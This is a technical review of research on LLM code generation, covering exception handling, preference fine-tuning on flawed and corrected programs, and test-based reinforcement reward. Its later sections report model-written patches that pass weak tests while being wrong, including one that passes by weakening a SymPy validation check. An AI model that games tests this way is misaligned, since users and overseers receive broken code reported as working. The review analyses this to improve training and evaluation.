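Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both of those difficulties and tested whether models could write the check itself. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, they took 304 methods from 75 open-source Java projects and deleted the statements that throw exceptions, along with the conditions around them. They kept the developers' tests, which check that each method throws an exception when it should, and asked models to restore the missing code.

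In one project, the original version of a method that starts a service for sending faxes throws an exception if the program starts the same service twice, because the second start could erase information from the first. Without that check, the method looks complete, and nothing in it suggests that a second start is an error. A developer's test shows that it is by starting the service twice and requiring the exception.

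The researchers compared a plain prompt, containing only the method and these tests, with their tool, ExCoder, which analyses the project and adds information to the prompt. This includes the variables and methods available to the new code, the correct way to create each exception, and the lines that run during each test. They scored the first attempt on the developers' tests of both normal and exceptional behaviour. For a stricter measure, they added tests that two automatic tools had generated from the original method.

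| Model and prompt | Passed developers' tests | Also passed generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, plain prompt | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, ExCoder | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini, plain prompt | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, ExCoder | 95.0% | 77.3% |

Even a small current model can usually write the code for an exception once someone has specified it. Much of the remaining difficulty under the plain prompt came from a lack of information about the project. Adding only the list of available variables and methods raised Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B's score from 73.4% to 81.5%. Information about which lines had run did not help on its own. The methods come from public repositories, so the models may have seen some of the originals in training, which would raise the scores for both prompts.

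The generated tests exposed checks that satisfied the developers' examples but behaved differently from the original code on other inputs. If a developer's test shows only that null should cause an exception, a model can pass by rejecting null alone, even if the original method also rejected empty strings. Zhong and colleagues caution that the generated tests record what the original code did, which isn't always what its developers intended. Still, GPT-5 Mini with ExCoder lost about 18 percentage points, which suggests that many of the restored conditions were narrower or wider than the originals, or tested a different property.

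Letting the model see its errors and try again raised its pass rate much more on the developers' tests than on the generated ones. After up to four rounds of repair, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B with ExCoder passed the developers' tests in 96.0% of attempts, an increase of ten points. On the stricter generated tests, it gained only three points, reaching 79.0%. Most of the extra successes therefore came from code that passed the developers' tests but didn't match the original's behaviour elsewhere.

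### Recovering from a failure

ExCoder's task was to signal a problem. Deciding how to handle one is harder, and the results are much worse. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied Android app code that may raise an exception at runtime. A model received the risky code and had to write the `catch` block, which determines what the app does after the failure.

In one example from the WordPress app, the exception originates several calls away, in a method that reads text from the screen. The app's developers caught it and fell back on another value, so the app kept running. With a plain prompt, the model wrote code that did not recover. With documentation about the methods involved, a model identified the right type of exception but only rethrew it. With the surrounding file in its prompt, a model planned a plausible recovery but did not connect it to the variables the code actually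 used.

CatchAll gives the model more context. It searches thousands of Android projects for records of which methods tend to raise which exceptions, traces the calls around the risky code through the project, and summarises how other developers handled similar failures. The researchers tested it on 100 cases from four apps, and each case has tests that trigger the exception.

GPT-4o passed the tests in 13% of cases with a plain prompt, 25% with RepoCoder, a general tool that retrieves related code from the same project, and 29% with CatchAll. CatchAll's advantage over plain prompting is substantial, but its advantage over RepoCoder is four cases out of a hundred and could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3, another 2024 model, passed in 10% of cases with a plain prompt, 23% with RepoCoder and 26% with CatchAll.

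CatchAll's score depended most on its records of which methods raise which exceptions. Removing them cut the score with GPT-4o from 29% to 9%, while removing the trace of surrounding calls cut it to 23% and removing the examples of handling cut it to 21%. GPT-4o often failed to identify which exception could occur. On a larger set of 1,000 cases, it named the exact exception type 39.2% of the time with a plain prompt and 53.6% with CatchAll.

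There are often several reasonable ways to handle an exception, and the tests fit the one that the app's developers chose, so the low scores are not all evidence of bad error handling. Tao and colleagues also compared the purpose of each handler, such as logging the error, retrying or returning a substitute value, with the developers' choice. CatchAll scored 60.1% on this measure and plain prompting scored 46.8%. Matching the developers is an imperfect goal, though, because they sometimes handle errors badly too, for example by hiding an error that someone should see.

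Current models may do much better than GPT-4o at this task. But a more capable model would still find part of it difficult, because the right way to handle an error depends on facts about the app that aren't in the risky code. A coding agent could find some of these facts by searching the project, much as CatchAll does automatically.

### Whole repositories

Most of these experiments concern single functions, where a model's remaining mistakes can be subtle. When models had to write a whole project at once, they more often failed at the basics. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave six models written requirements for 61 Python repositories, along with diagrams of the classes and functions each should contain. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The highest average pass rate on the tests was 19.39%. When the models generated a repository all at once, they passed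 an average of 25.5% of tests for projects under 500 lines and 5.8% for projects of 2,000 lines or more.

The researchers sorted the failures by the error Python reported. Assertion errors, which occur when a result differs from the one a test requires, made up 54.3%. Another 14.3% were type errors, often caused by a model changing the names or types of a function's inputs. Errors that can stop the code from running at all accounted for 9.1%.

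These categories can't be used to count the edge cases the models missed. An assertion error may come from an unhandled empty list, but in one of the study's examples it came from a function that returned nothing, so it failed on an ordinary input too. Other functions had no working body, so testing them with unusual inputs can't reveal a missing check. One example does resemble a missing case, in which a generated program accepted student registrations in two data formats but teacher registrations in only one.

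The models in the benchmark also could not run their code or correct it after seeing an error, which is less typical now that coding agents do both. Agents should therefore fix a missing return value or a misnamed input more easily than a missing check, because the first two show up as soon as someone calls the function, while a missing check shows up only if a test contains the right input. In the repair rounds with ExCoder, feedback likewise fixed far more of the failures that the tests exposed than of those they did not.

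None of these studies repeated the same tasks and labels with successive generations of models, so their percentages don't form a trend. Within individual studies, stronger models misread fewer requests and made fewer syntax errors, and larger models omitted fewer checks but still omitted some. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with agents from 2026, even the newest models left out bounds checks when similar code lacked them. An agent that ran its project's ordinary tests would have noticed the omission only if a test used an input long enough to cross the boundary.

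## Fine-tuning on pairs of flawed and corrected programs

If a model can write a check when the prompt points to the need for it, it might also learn to write the check without that hint. One way to teach this is preference optimisation on pairs of flawed and corrected programs. This trains the model to avoid the flawed program, whereas the experiments that produced emergent misalignment trained models to imitate flawed programs.

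### Where the pairs come from

Public projects keep a history of every change, or commit, so the code before and after a security fix forms a pair. SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024), two early methods for training models to write secure code, used such pairs. SVEN left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a small set of vectors that steer it towards secure code. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Sivapiran (2026) reports that SVEN raised the share of secure programs written by the model CodeGen-2.7B from 59.1% to 92.3%. SafeCoder mixed security fixes into ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

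Real fixes show faults that programmers missed, but they are scarce. *PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits produced only 465 usable entries, and notes that programmers correct most insecure code before committing it. Mistakes that a careful programmer catches while typing therefore leave no record, though a model may still make them. Many fixes also make sense only within their own project.

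A developer can name a weakness and ask a stronger model for an insecure and a secure version of the same program. This covers many weaknesses at low cost, but the programs are artificial, and the "secure" version may not be secure.

The third source is the model being trained. Developers sample several answers to a request and use tests or a static analysis tool to separate good from bad. These pairs contain mistakes the model makes, written in its own style. They can't contain mistakes that the tests or the tool fail to detect. And if every sample of `last_n` omits the check for zero, there is no corrected version to pair with the flawed one.

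### The DPO objective

For a request x, call the corrected program y⁺ and the flawed one y⁻. The loss that DPO minimises, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, write out before modifying it, is:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]
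$$

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to program y after request x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually saved after supervised fine-tuning. Each fraction therefore measures how much training has changed a program's probability, and its logarithm is positive if the program has become more likely.
- β scales those changes.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when training has changed both programs equally.
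- 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

Suppose the frozen copy writes `last_n` with a check for zero 40% of the time and without one 60% of the time, and training changes these figures to 80% and 20%. The corrected program is now twice as likely and the flawed one a third as likely, so with β set to 1, the number inside σ is log 6, or about 1.79, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15. With β at 0.05, the value Xu and colleagues used for DPO, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.65, so training continues to raise the odds of the corrected program over the flawed one. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the frozen copy.

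The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the corrected program changes relative to that of the flawed one. The loss also falls if both programs become less likely, provided the flawed one's log-probability drops more, so DPO does not guarantee that the model will write the corrected program more often.

### Why a few tokens get lost

A program's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Both programs in the `last_n` pair start with the same line, so its terms cancel exactly when one program's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. The next token is `if` in the corrected version and `return` in the flawed one, and this is the choice that training should change. Both programs end with `return items[-n:]`, but the terms for that line don't cancel because it follows the check in the corrected version.

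The leftover terms hardly matter in a function this short. But if the fix is in the middle of a long program, 400 identical tokens might follow it. If the difference between the two programs shifts by 0.005 on each of these tokens, the total is 2, more than the 1.79 that the model gained by learning the check. The model can therefore lower its loss by slightly changing the probabilities it assigns to code unrelated to the fault.

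Supervised fine-tuning has a simpler version of the problem, since a 12-token check in a 600-token program is 2% of the tokens the model learns to imitate. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the frozen copy of the model and compares the average log-probability per token, so the check is again 2% of the tokens averaged for the corrected program.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to one question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The programs began and ended alike but differed at a few points in the middle. When the model continued from a correct version of those few points, 90.02% of its programs were correct, compared with 3.17% when it continued from an incorrect version.

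### Training only on the lines that differ

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) got pairs of flawed and corrected programs from GPT-4o. They restricted the comparison to the tokens that differ between the two programs, a method they call localized preference optimization.

DiSCo is a dataset of 9,987 examples covering 431 CWE categories. To build it, researchers collected 534 descriptions of security problems from MITRE's website and the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, two static analysis tools, along with the names of 75 Python libraries that are easy to use insecurely. They combined these into 10,000 prompts for GPT-4o, each asking for a programming task, an insecure solution, a secure one and an explanation of both. In 37.4% of cases the supposedly secure program still had a security issue, so they sent the tools' findings back to GPT-4o for one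 round of corrections, which reduced the figure to 12.7%.

Two more rounds of correction reduced the share of faulty programs only to 9.4% and made the programs needlessly elaborate. Training StarCoder2-7B on these versions slightly worsened both its security and its general coding ability.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write an explanation of the likely weakness and its fix, and then the secure program. In the preference stage, the researchers used a standard text-comparison library to mark each token that appears in only one program of a pair. This gives two masks, m⁺ and m⁻, with 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. The score for a pair is:

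$$
\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t)
$$

Here |y| is the length of a program, and each token's probability depends on the request, the explanation and the code before it. The loss is −log σ(Δ − γ), where γ is the margin by which the secure program's score should exceed the insecure program's. Unmarked tokens contribute nothing to Δ, so the model can't reach the margin by changing their probabilities.

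For `last_n`, the comparison would mark only the added check, because every token in the flawed version also appears in the corrected one. The loss would then only raise the probability of the check, but this also makes the flawed version less likely, since `if` and `return` are alternatives at the same position.

This loss alone does not protect the rest of the program. Saqib and colleagues found that models learned to produce incoherent code, or code that Python can't parse, and the tools may find no vulnerability in such code. They therefore added a small imitation loss on the unmarked tokens of the secure program.

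The table shows the share of valid programs with at least one reported issue on the SecurityEval benchmark, and pass@1 on MBXP, a set of ordinary programming tasks.

| Model | Insecure: original | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After localized training | MBXP: fine-tuning | MBXP: localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 20.9% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 44.3% | 40.8% |
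| Mistral, 7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% | 42.1% |
| StarCoder2, 7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 47.5% | 44.9% |

In every model, supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs accounted for more than half of the total reduction in insecure programs. Ordinary DPO added almost nothing to that reduction, while localized training lowered the share of insecure programs by a further 8 to 20 percentage points. Across four security benchmarks, localized training did best in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Phi-2 on one benchmark, where the model produced more insecure programs after localized training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

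The trained models still solve more ordinary tasks than the originals, as Saqib and colleagues emphasise, but that improvement came from fine-tuning, and localized training reversed some of it, by up to 3.5 points on MBXP. On a second set of ordinary tasks, three models did slightly better than after fine-tuning, but Mistral's pass@1 fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. When the researchers read some of the failures, they found extra `try`/`except` blocks (Python's form of `try`/`catch`) and complicated wrappers in place of simple library functions. Without the imitation loss, performance on ordinary tasks fell much more. StarCoder2's insecure share fell further, to 8.0%, but its pass@1 on the second set dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%.

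The security scores may overstate how secure the programs are. CodeQL and Bandit helped correct the training data and then graded the results, so a model could learn what satisfies these two tools. The security measure also included no functional tests, so a program could score well by leaving out the risky feature the user wanted.

With a prompt that drew attention to security, GPT-4o wrote insecure programs in 53.2% of SecurityEval cases, far more often than the small StarCoder2 model fine-tuned on pairs GPT-4o had written. When GPT-4o wrote those pairs, its prompt named the weakness and, for corrections, included a report from two analysis tools. The smaller model learned from the pairs to write programs like GPT-4o's corrected ones without being given that information.

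### Finding a model's own mistakes

Xu and colleagues' method, ProSec, starts with a model that has finished its normal training and looks for requests that lead it to write flawed code. Ordinary requests are inefficient for this, as only about 0.7% of those in a standard training set led to code with a detectable weakness.

To make better requests, the researchers asked a general-purpose model which programming situations tend to cause a given weakness in a given language, then had it combine one of those situations with an ordinary request. In their example, a request for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string became a request for a Java web application that shows this character along with the text the user typed. The new request sounds natural and never mentions security. But if the program copies the user's text into the page unchanged, an attacker can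 type a script that runs in another visitor's browser, a weakness called cross-site scripting. For each combination of language and weakness, the researchers generated 10,000 requests for about $5 and kept the 2,000 most varied. The new requests triggered about 25 times as many flawed programs as the originals.

The model in training then answers each request several times, and a static analysis tool flags the flawed programs. The researchers show the model each flawed program with the tool's finding, ask for a fix, and keep the fixes that pass the tool's checks. Xu and colleagues observed that models could often repair their own flawed first attempts, which again suggests that the flaws came from the models' default behavior.

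They repaired each flawed answer rather than pairing it with another answer that the tool accepted, because an analysis tool can accept a program that doesn't do the task. Suppose the task is to list the files in a directory that the user names. The flawed program inserts the name into a system command, so a user can add a second command that deletes files. Another program might always list a fixed directory called `example`, and the tool would report no fault even though the program ignores the name the user gives.

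Repair doesn't remove this problem completely. The corrected program that Xu and colleagues show for this case passes the command to Python's `os.system` as a list. That function accepts only a string, so the program would stop with an error. The example is an illustration, but a tool that never runs the code could easily let the same mistake into the training data.

### Pairs that discourage unnecessary fixes

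A model that sees only security pairs may learn to apply the fixes everywhere. If every preferred program calls a function named `sanitize`, the model could start calling it in programs that just print text, where it would alter harmless output. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs with the opposite preference. For the original request about the non-repeating character, they rank the model's normal program above the one with the security fix. Together, the two kinds of pair teach the model to add the protection only where the task calls for it.

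There are many more of these candidate pairs than training needs. To choose among them, the researchers train a trial copy of the model on the security pairs alone, saving it every 100 steps. They then look for normal programs that the model became less likely to generate as it became more likely to generate the corresponding fixes, since security training is displacing these programs.

The amount of this data strongly affects both the security and the usefulness of the model's programs. When the researchers used only a tenth of the candidates, the vulnerable share of the model's programs fell to 5.9%, but it solved only 15.3% of ordinary tasks. With seven tenths, 25.6% of its programs were vulnerable, and it solved 45.1% of the tasks. A very low rate of vulnerabilities can therefore be a sign that the model has stopped writing useful programs.

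In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained two models on ProSec's data or on SafeCoder's and tested them on PurpleLlama, a benchmark of requests that tend to elicit insecure code:

| Model | Vulnerable: original | SafeCoder data | ProSec data | Ordinary tasks: original | ProSec data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% | 34.5% | 39.9% |

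The paper describes the ProSec models as 25.2% and 35.4% more secure than the SafeCoder ones. These figures are relative reductions in the share of programs that were vulnerable, and the absolute reductions are 11 and 14 percentage points. Part of the advantage comes from the size of ProSec's dataset, which is about seven times larger. In a test on a smaller sample, a model trained on SafeCoder's data wrote vulnerable programs 33.1% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on an equal amount of ProSec's data and 25.0% for one trained on all of it. ProSec therefore kept about half of its advantage when the datasets were the same size.

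These gains came from applying SimPO to whole programs, so localization isn't always necessary, even though this kind of loss barely helped in Saqib and colleagues' experiment. Among other differences, the results might diverge because Saqib and colleagues had already fine-tuned their models on the secure programs from the same pairs, and because those programs came from GPT-4o, whereas ProSec's came from the model being trained. The choice of loss also mattered within ProSec. DPO reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 40.8% to 34.7%, and SimPO reduced it to 25.4%, although the researchers had tuned SimPO's settings more thoroughly.

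A coding tool could instead run the analysis tool after each answer and have the model revise any flawed code. With up to five revisions, Phi-3-mini without this training reached 26.3%, close to the trained model's 25.0%, and with up to ten it reached 19.4%. Training saves time on every request, but a coding agent that can wait may do as well without it.

### Pairs for correct answers

Preference training can also target ordinary bugs, provided there is a way to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Collections of programming requests often lack tests, so *CodeDPO* (2024) has the model write both the programs and the tests. Each time a program passes a test, both gain points. After a few rounds of scoring, programs that pass well-supported tests score higher.

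Suppose eight of ten programs for `last_n` are the one-line version and two handle zero. If a test requires an empty list for zero, the two that handle zero pass it along with every test the others pass, so they rank highest. If no test tries zero, all ten tie. If the model writes a test that wrongly expects the whole list, the eight one-line programs pass it, which counts in the test's favor, and training could then teach the model the bug. The method can find a check that the model writes only occasionally, but it has no outside source for the correct behavior.

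Focused-DPO also uses this scoring, but concentrates training on the code that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. For each request, Zhang and colleagues choose a correct and an incorrect program that differ greatly in score but share a long beginning and ending. In the loss, they double the weight of the part that differs and ignore the ending of the incorrect program. They report a relative improvement of 42.86% on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, even for a Qwen2.5-Coder model that had already had extensive preference training. Few models solve these programming competition problems, so the gain may represent only a small number of extra solutions.

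Sivapiran tested pairs without localization on five open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For functional training, he randomly chose one passing and one failing answer to each request. For non-functional training, he made pairs about instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation, but not security. Another language model scored these qualities from 0 to 10. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, he reports average relative gains of 4.9% on functional tasks and 10.6% on non-functional ones, with improvements in 51% and 53% of cases.

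The averages overstate the gains. HumanEval+ adds many tests to each HumanEval problem, so it catches more missed edge cases. On this benchmark, DPO raised the score of one of the five instruction-tuned models from 64.0% to 65.9%, left three unchanged and lowered Llama 3's from 54.9% to 50.6%. On the non-functional scale, Llama 3 rose from 5.42 to 6.53, CodeLlama fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the other three changed by 0.03 or less. The average of those five relative changes is slightly below zero, so the 10.6% figure probably averages only the cases that improved.

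The thesis also shows how hard it can be to judge which program in a pair is better. Its example of good error handling is a function that checks that its input is a list, raising a `TypeError` if not, before removing duplicates. The version without the check supposedly crashes when the input is `None`, but that crash is also a `TypeError`, with a less helpful message. The check also rejects tuples, which the simpler version handles correctly. If a judge preferred the longer program, training on that preference would teach the model to reject valid input.

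### Weaknesses and languages outside the pairs

Saqib and colleagues tested whether training on pairs also reduces weaknesses that the pairs don't cover. They removed from DiSCo every CWE category that appears in two of their security benchmarks, SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, and trained StarCoder2 on the rest. The insecure share of the model's code fell from 56.3% to 16.6% on SecurityEval, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset. On LLMSecEval, it fell from 65.8% to 18.5%, compared with 12.6%. The model therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the full dataset's improvement without any pairs labelled with the weaknesses in the benchmarks.

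The categories overlap, however. MITRE lists command injection as CWE-77 and operating-system command injection as CWE-78, so removing one category from training can leave very similar examples under another. The model had also learned to write a security explanation before any program, which could help with unfamiliar weaknesses. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the same two analysis tools graded the results. A stricter test would remove whole families of related weaknesses from training and run attacks against the generated programs.

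There is less evidence on whether training in one programming language improves code in another. Saqib and colleagues trained and tested only in Python. Xu and colleagues tested ProSec in five languages, but their method creates pairs for each language it targets, so the results don't show whether pairs in Java would improve code in C. Gains can be uneven even when the training includes pairs in every target language. For Phi-4-mini, the vulnerable share of C++ programs fell from 34.0% to 14.8%, while the share for JavaScript barely changed, from 57.1% to 56.8%.

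All of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their security tests consist mostly of short, separate requests. Saqib and colleagues describe their own benchmarks as small and easy, and suggest trying the method on tasks from real repositories. In those tasks, a trained model would also encounter insecure code in neighbouring files, and Sun and colleagues found that even much stronger agents copy such code.

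## Rewarding programs for passing tests

To train a model on pairs of programs, a developer first needs to know which program in each pair is better. With test-based reward, the developer finds out by running the programs against tests. The same tests can be run on any number of new attempts, so the model trains on its current mistakes instead of a fixed collection of old ones.

### From test results to an update

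In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at a task, such as `last_n`. An attempt that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, and the next round begins with the updated model.

The size of each adjustment depends on how the other attempts did. In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, every attempt gets a score called its advantage. For G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt i as:

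$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. An attempt that beats the group's average has a positive advantage, and training raises the probability of its tokens in proportion to that advantage. A negative advantage lowers the probability. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model and, like DPO, discourages the model from drifting far from a frozen copy.

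If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets -0.38. If seven pass, each gets 0.38 and the failure gets -2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. This helps when a rare passing program includes a check that the model seldom writes.

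Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the tests don't identify which line caused a failure. But the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all the programs share an opening line, the adjustments to that line roughly cancel, much as they do in DPO. Training therefore mainly affects the point where the programs diverge.

### A bug that the tests miss

Suppose the tests for `last_n` use non-empty lists and choose n at random from 0 to 199. The one-line version, `items[-n:]`, fails only when n is 0, which is 1 input in 200. The chance that k random tests all miss the bug is:

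$$
\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^k
$$

The chance that none of the tests tries zero is about 90% for 20 tests and 0.7% for 1,000. More training doesn't make up for tests that miss zero, because developers usually choose the tests for a task once and reuse them, so the one-line version passes every time the model writes it.

Suppose the model writes eight attempts, and only three handle zero. Without a test at zero, all eight pass and get a reward of 1. Each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the edge case. (The standard deviation is also zero, so developers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

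The result is slightly worse if one of the five has a typing error and fails. The other seven attempts then each get an advantage of 0.38, including the four that return the whole list when given zero, so training reinforces the bug along with the rest of those programs.

If we add a test that calls `last_n` with n equal to 0 and expects an empty list, three of the original eight attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each program that handles zero gets an advantage of about 1.29, and each of the others gets about -0.77. This single test separates the two kinds of program, which 1,000 random tests would probably, but not certainly, have done.

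The new test also accepts any correct way of handling zero. A program that returns `items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]` passes without an `if`, because the slice starts in the right place for every non-negative n. Preference training on a pair whose better program contains an `if` would instead favour solutions that use an `if`.

Even a good test provides no training signal unless at least one attempt passes it. If the model handles zero in 40% of its attempts, a group of eight will almost always contain at least one that does. If only 1% of attempts do, all eight fail in about 92% of groups, and the advantages in those groups are again zero. Test-based reward is therefore better at making an occasional behavior common than at introducing a new one.

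Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward are common. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a coding agent on 2,699 tasks from real repositories, with eight attempts at each. They used an algorithm closely related to GRPO, with the same advantage formula. In one of their three main runs, the share of groups in which all attempts passed or all failed rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last. The rise came from tasks that the model now solved every time. Once the model solves a task on all eight attempts, it can learn nothing more from that task, even if all eight programs fail on an input that the tests leave out.

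These figures come from tasks that Du and colleagues had selected for suitable difficulty. In the unselected pool, another model had failed 72.7% of tasks in all four trials and solved 13.4% in all four. Training on a random sample of that pool brought no improvement.

### Credit for some of the tests

One remedy for groups in which every program fails is partial credit, a reward equal to the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this with all-or-nothing reward across several models and training methods. Partial credit gave the models differences to learn from more often but did not reliably improve their final performance.

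The running example suggests why. Suppose `last_n` has ten tests, one of them at zero. Three attempts pass all ten, four fail only at zero, and one is broken and passes none, so the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The average is 0.825, so the four attempts with the zero bug have a positive advantage, about 0.24, and training makes them more likely. With all-or-nothing reward, their advantage would have been about -0.77.

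Under partial credit, a program that misses an edge case loses little reward because it fails few tests. The study gives a similar explanation, that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of progress towards a fully correct program. It also found that partly correct programs in the same group can pull the model in conflicting directions.

### Programs that pass and are wrong

Researchers have audited several benchmarks that grade programs with the same kind of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit, and it introduced HumanEval+, the benchmark that Sivapiran later used.

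HumanEval averaged 9.6 tests per problem. For each problem, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs, then generated around 1,000 more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. A reference solution supplied the expected answers. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also wrote preconditions so that programs would not be judged on invalid inputs.

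With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. In one problem, the program had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. On the original inputs, the output happened to be in the right order.

Most of the fall in GPT-4's score came from a small number of tests. Liu and colleagues tried keeping the original tests and adding only those needed for a particular purpose:

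| Tests used | Average number per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus enough to run every branch the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

A mutant is a version of a program made deliberately faulty, here by a small edit such as changing `<` to `<=`. The tests that caught other models' mistakes, only about four extra per problem, accounted for about four fifths of the fall in GPT-4's score. Requiring tests to run every line of a program is a much weaker standard than requiring them to catch mistakes. For example, a single test with n equal to 3 runs every line of `last_n`, which has only one line.

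The audit also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including five that failed on edge cases such as an empty list. Another solution, meant to validate dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. If a developer used that solution to generate expected answers, a correct program would fail on that date.

### Patches to real projects

HumanEval's problems are short exercises. SWE-bench gives a model a real issue from an open-source Python project and asks for code changes that resolve it. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made to resolve the issue. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers checked. Model developers build training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes splitting a developer's change into a fix and its tests, restoring the project to its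 state before the change, and using the test result as the reward.

To check a patch for an issue, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited for that issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches from three tools, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's check failed. They also had a model write tests to compare each generated patch with the human one, which revealed differences in 29.6% of passing patches. These differences don't necessarily make a patch wrong. They inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand, and 28.6% were definitely incorrect. Overall, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

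One of those patches passed by weakening a check. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it reject ordinary points too when the user turned off automatic evaluation. The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted invalid points as well as ordinary ones. The benchmark's tests didn't try an invalid point, so the patch passed. In training, it would have earned the same reward as the human fix.

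Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added tests more aggressively. For each human fix, they had a language model write tests for nearby code that the existing tests didn't run. Then they had it write mutants of the fix (plausible but wrong patches that still passed) and more tests to reject them. They strengthened the tests in about half of the 500 tasks, whereas an earlier tool, *UTBoost* (2025), had identified insufficient tests in 26.

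The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

That is nearly twice the estimate by Wang and colleagues, though some of the difference may come from what each study counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues' main example is a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first. At least 25 generated patches don't, so they fail when the password is set as a number. The original tests used only text passwords. If a number is a valid setting, the patches miss an edge case. Otherwise they can fairly assume the password is text, and the new test is stricter than the task. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid unfair tests by relaxing those that rejected equivalent solutions, but they used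 a vote among three language models to decide which solutions were equivalent.

Human maintainers are stricter still. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR estimates that maintainers would not accept about half of the model-written patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness.

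Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style as well as failure to solve the issue and damage to other code, so the half they rejected is not an estimate of how many were buggy. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to reviewers, as a human contributor would. The result is mainly a reminder that a test-based reward can't distinguish a patch that a maintainer would accept from one they would object to.

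### Programs that fail and are right

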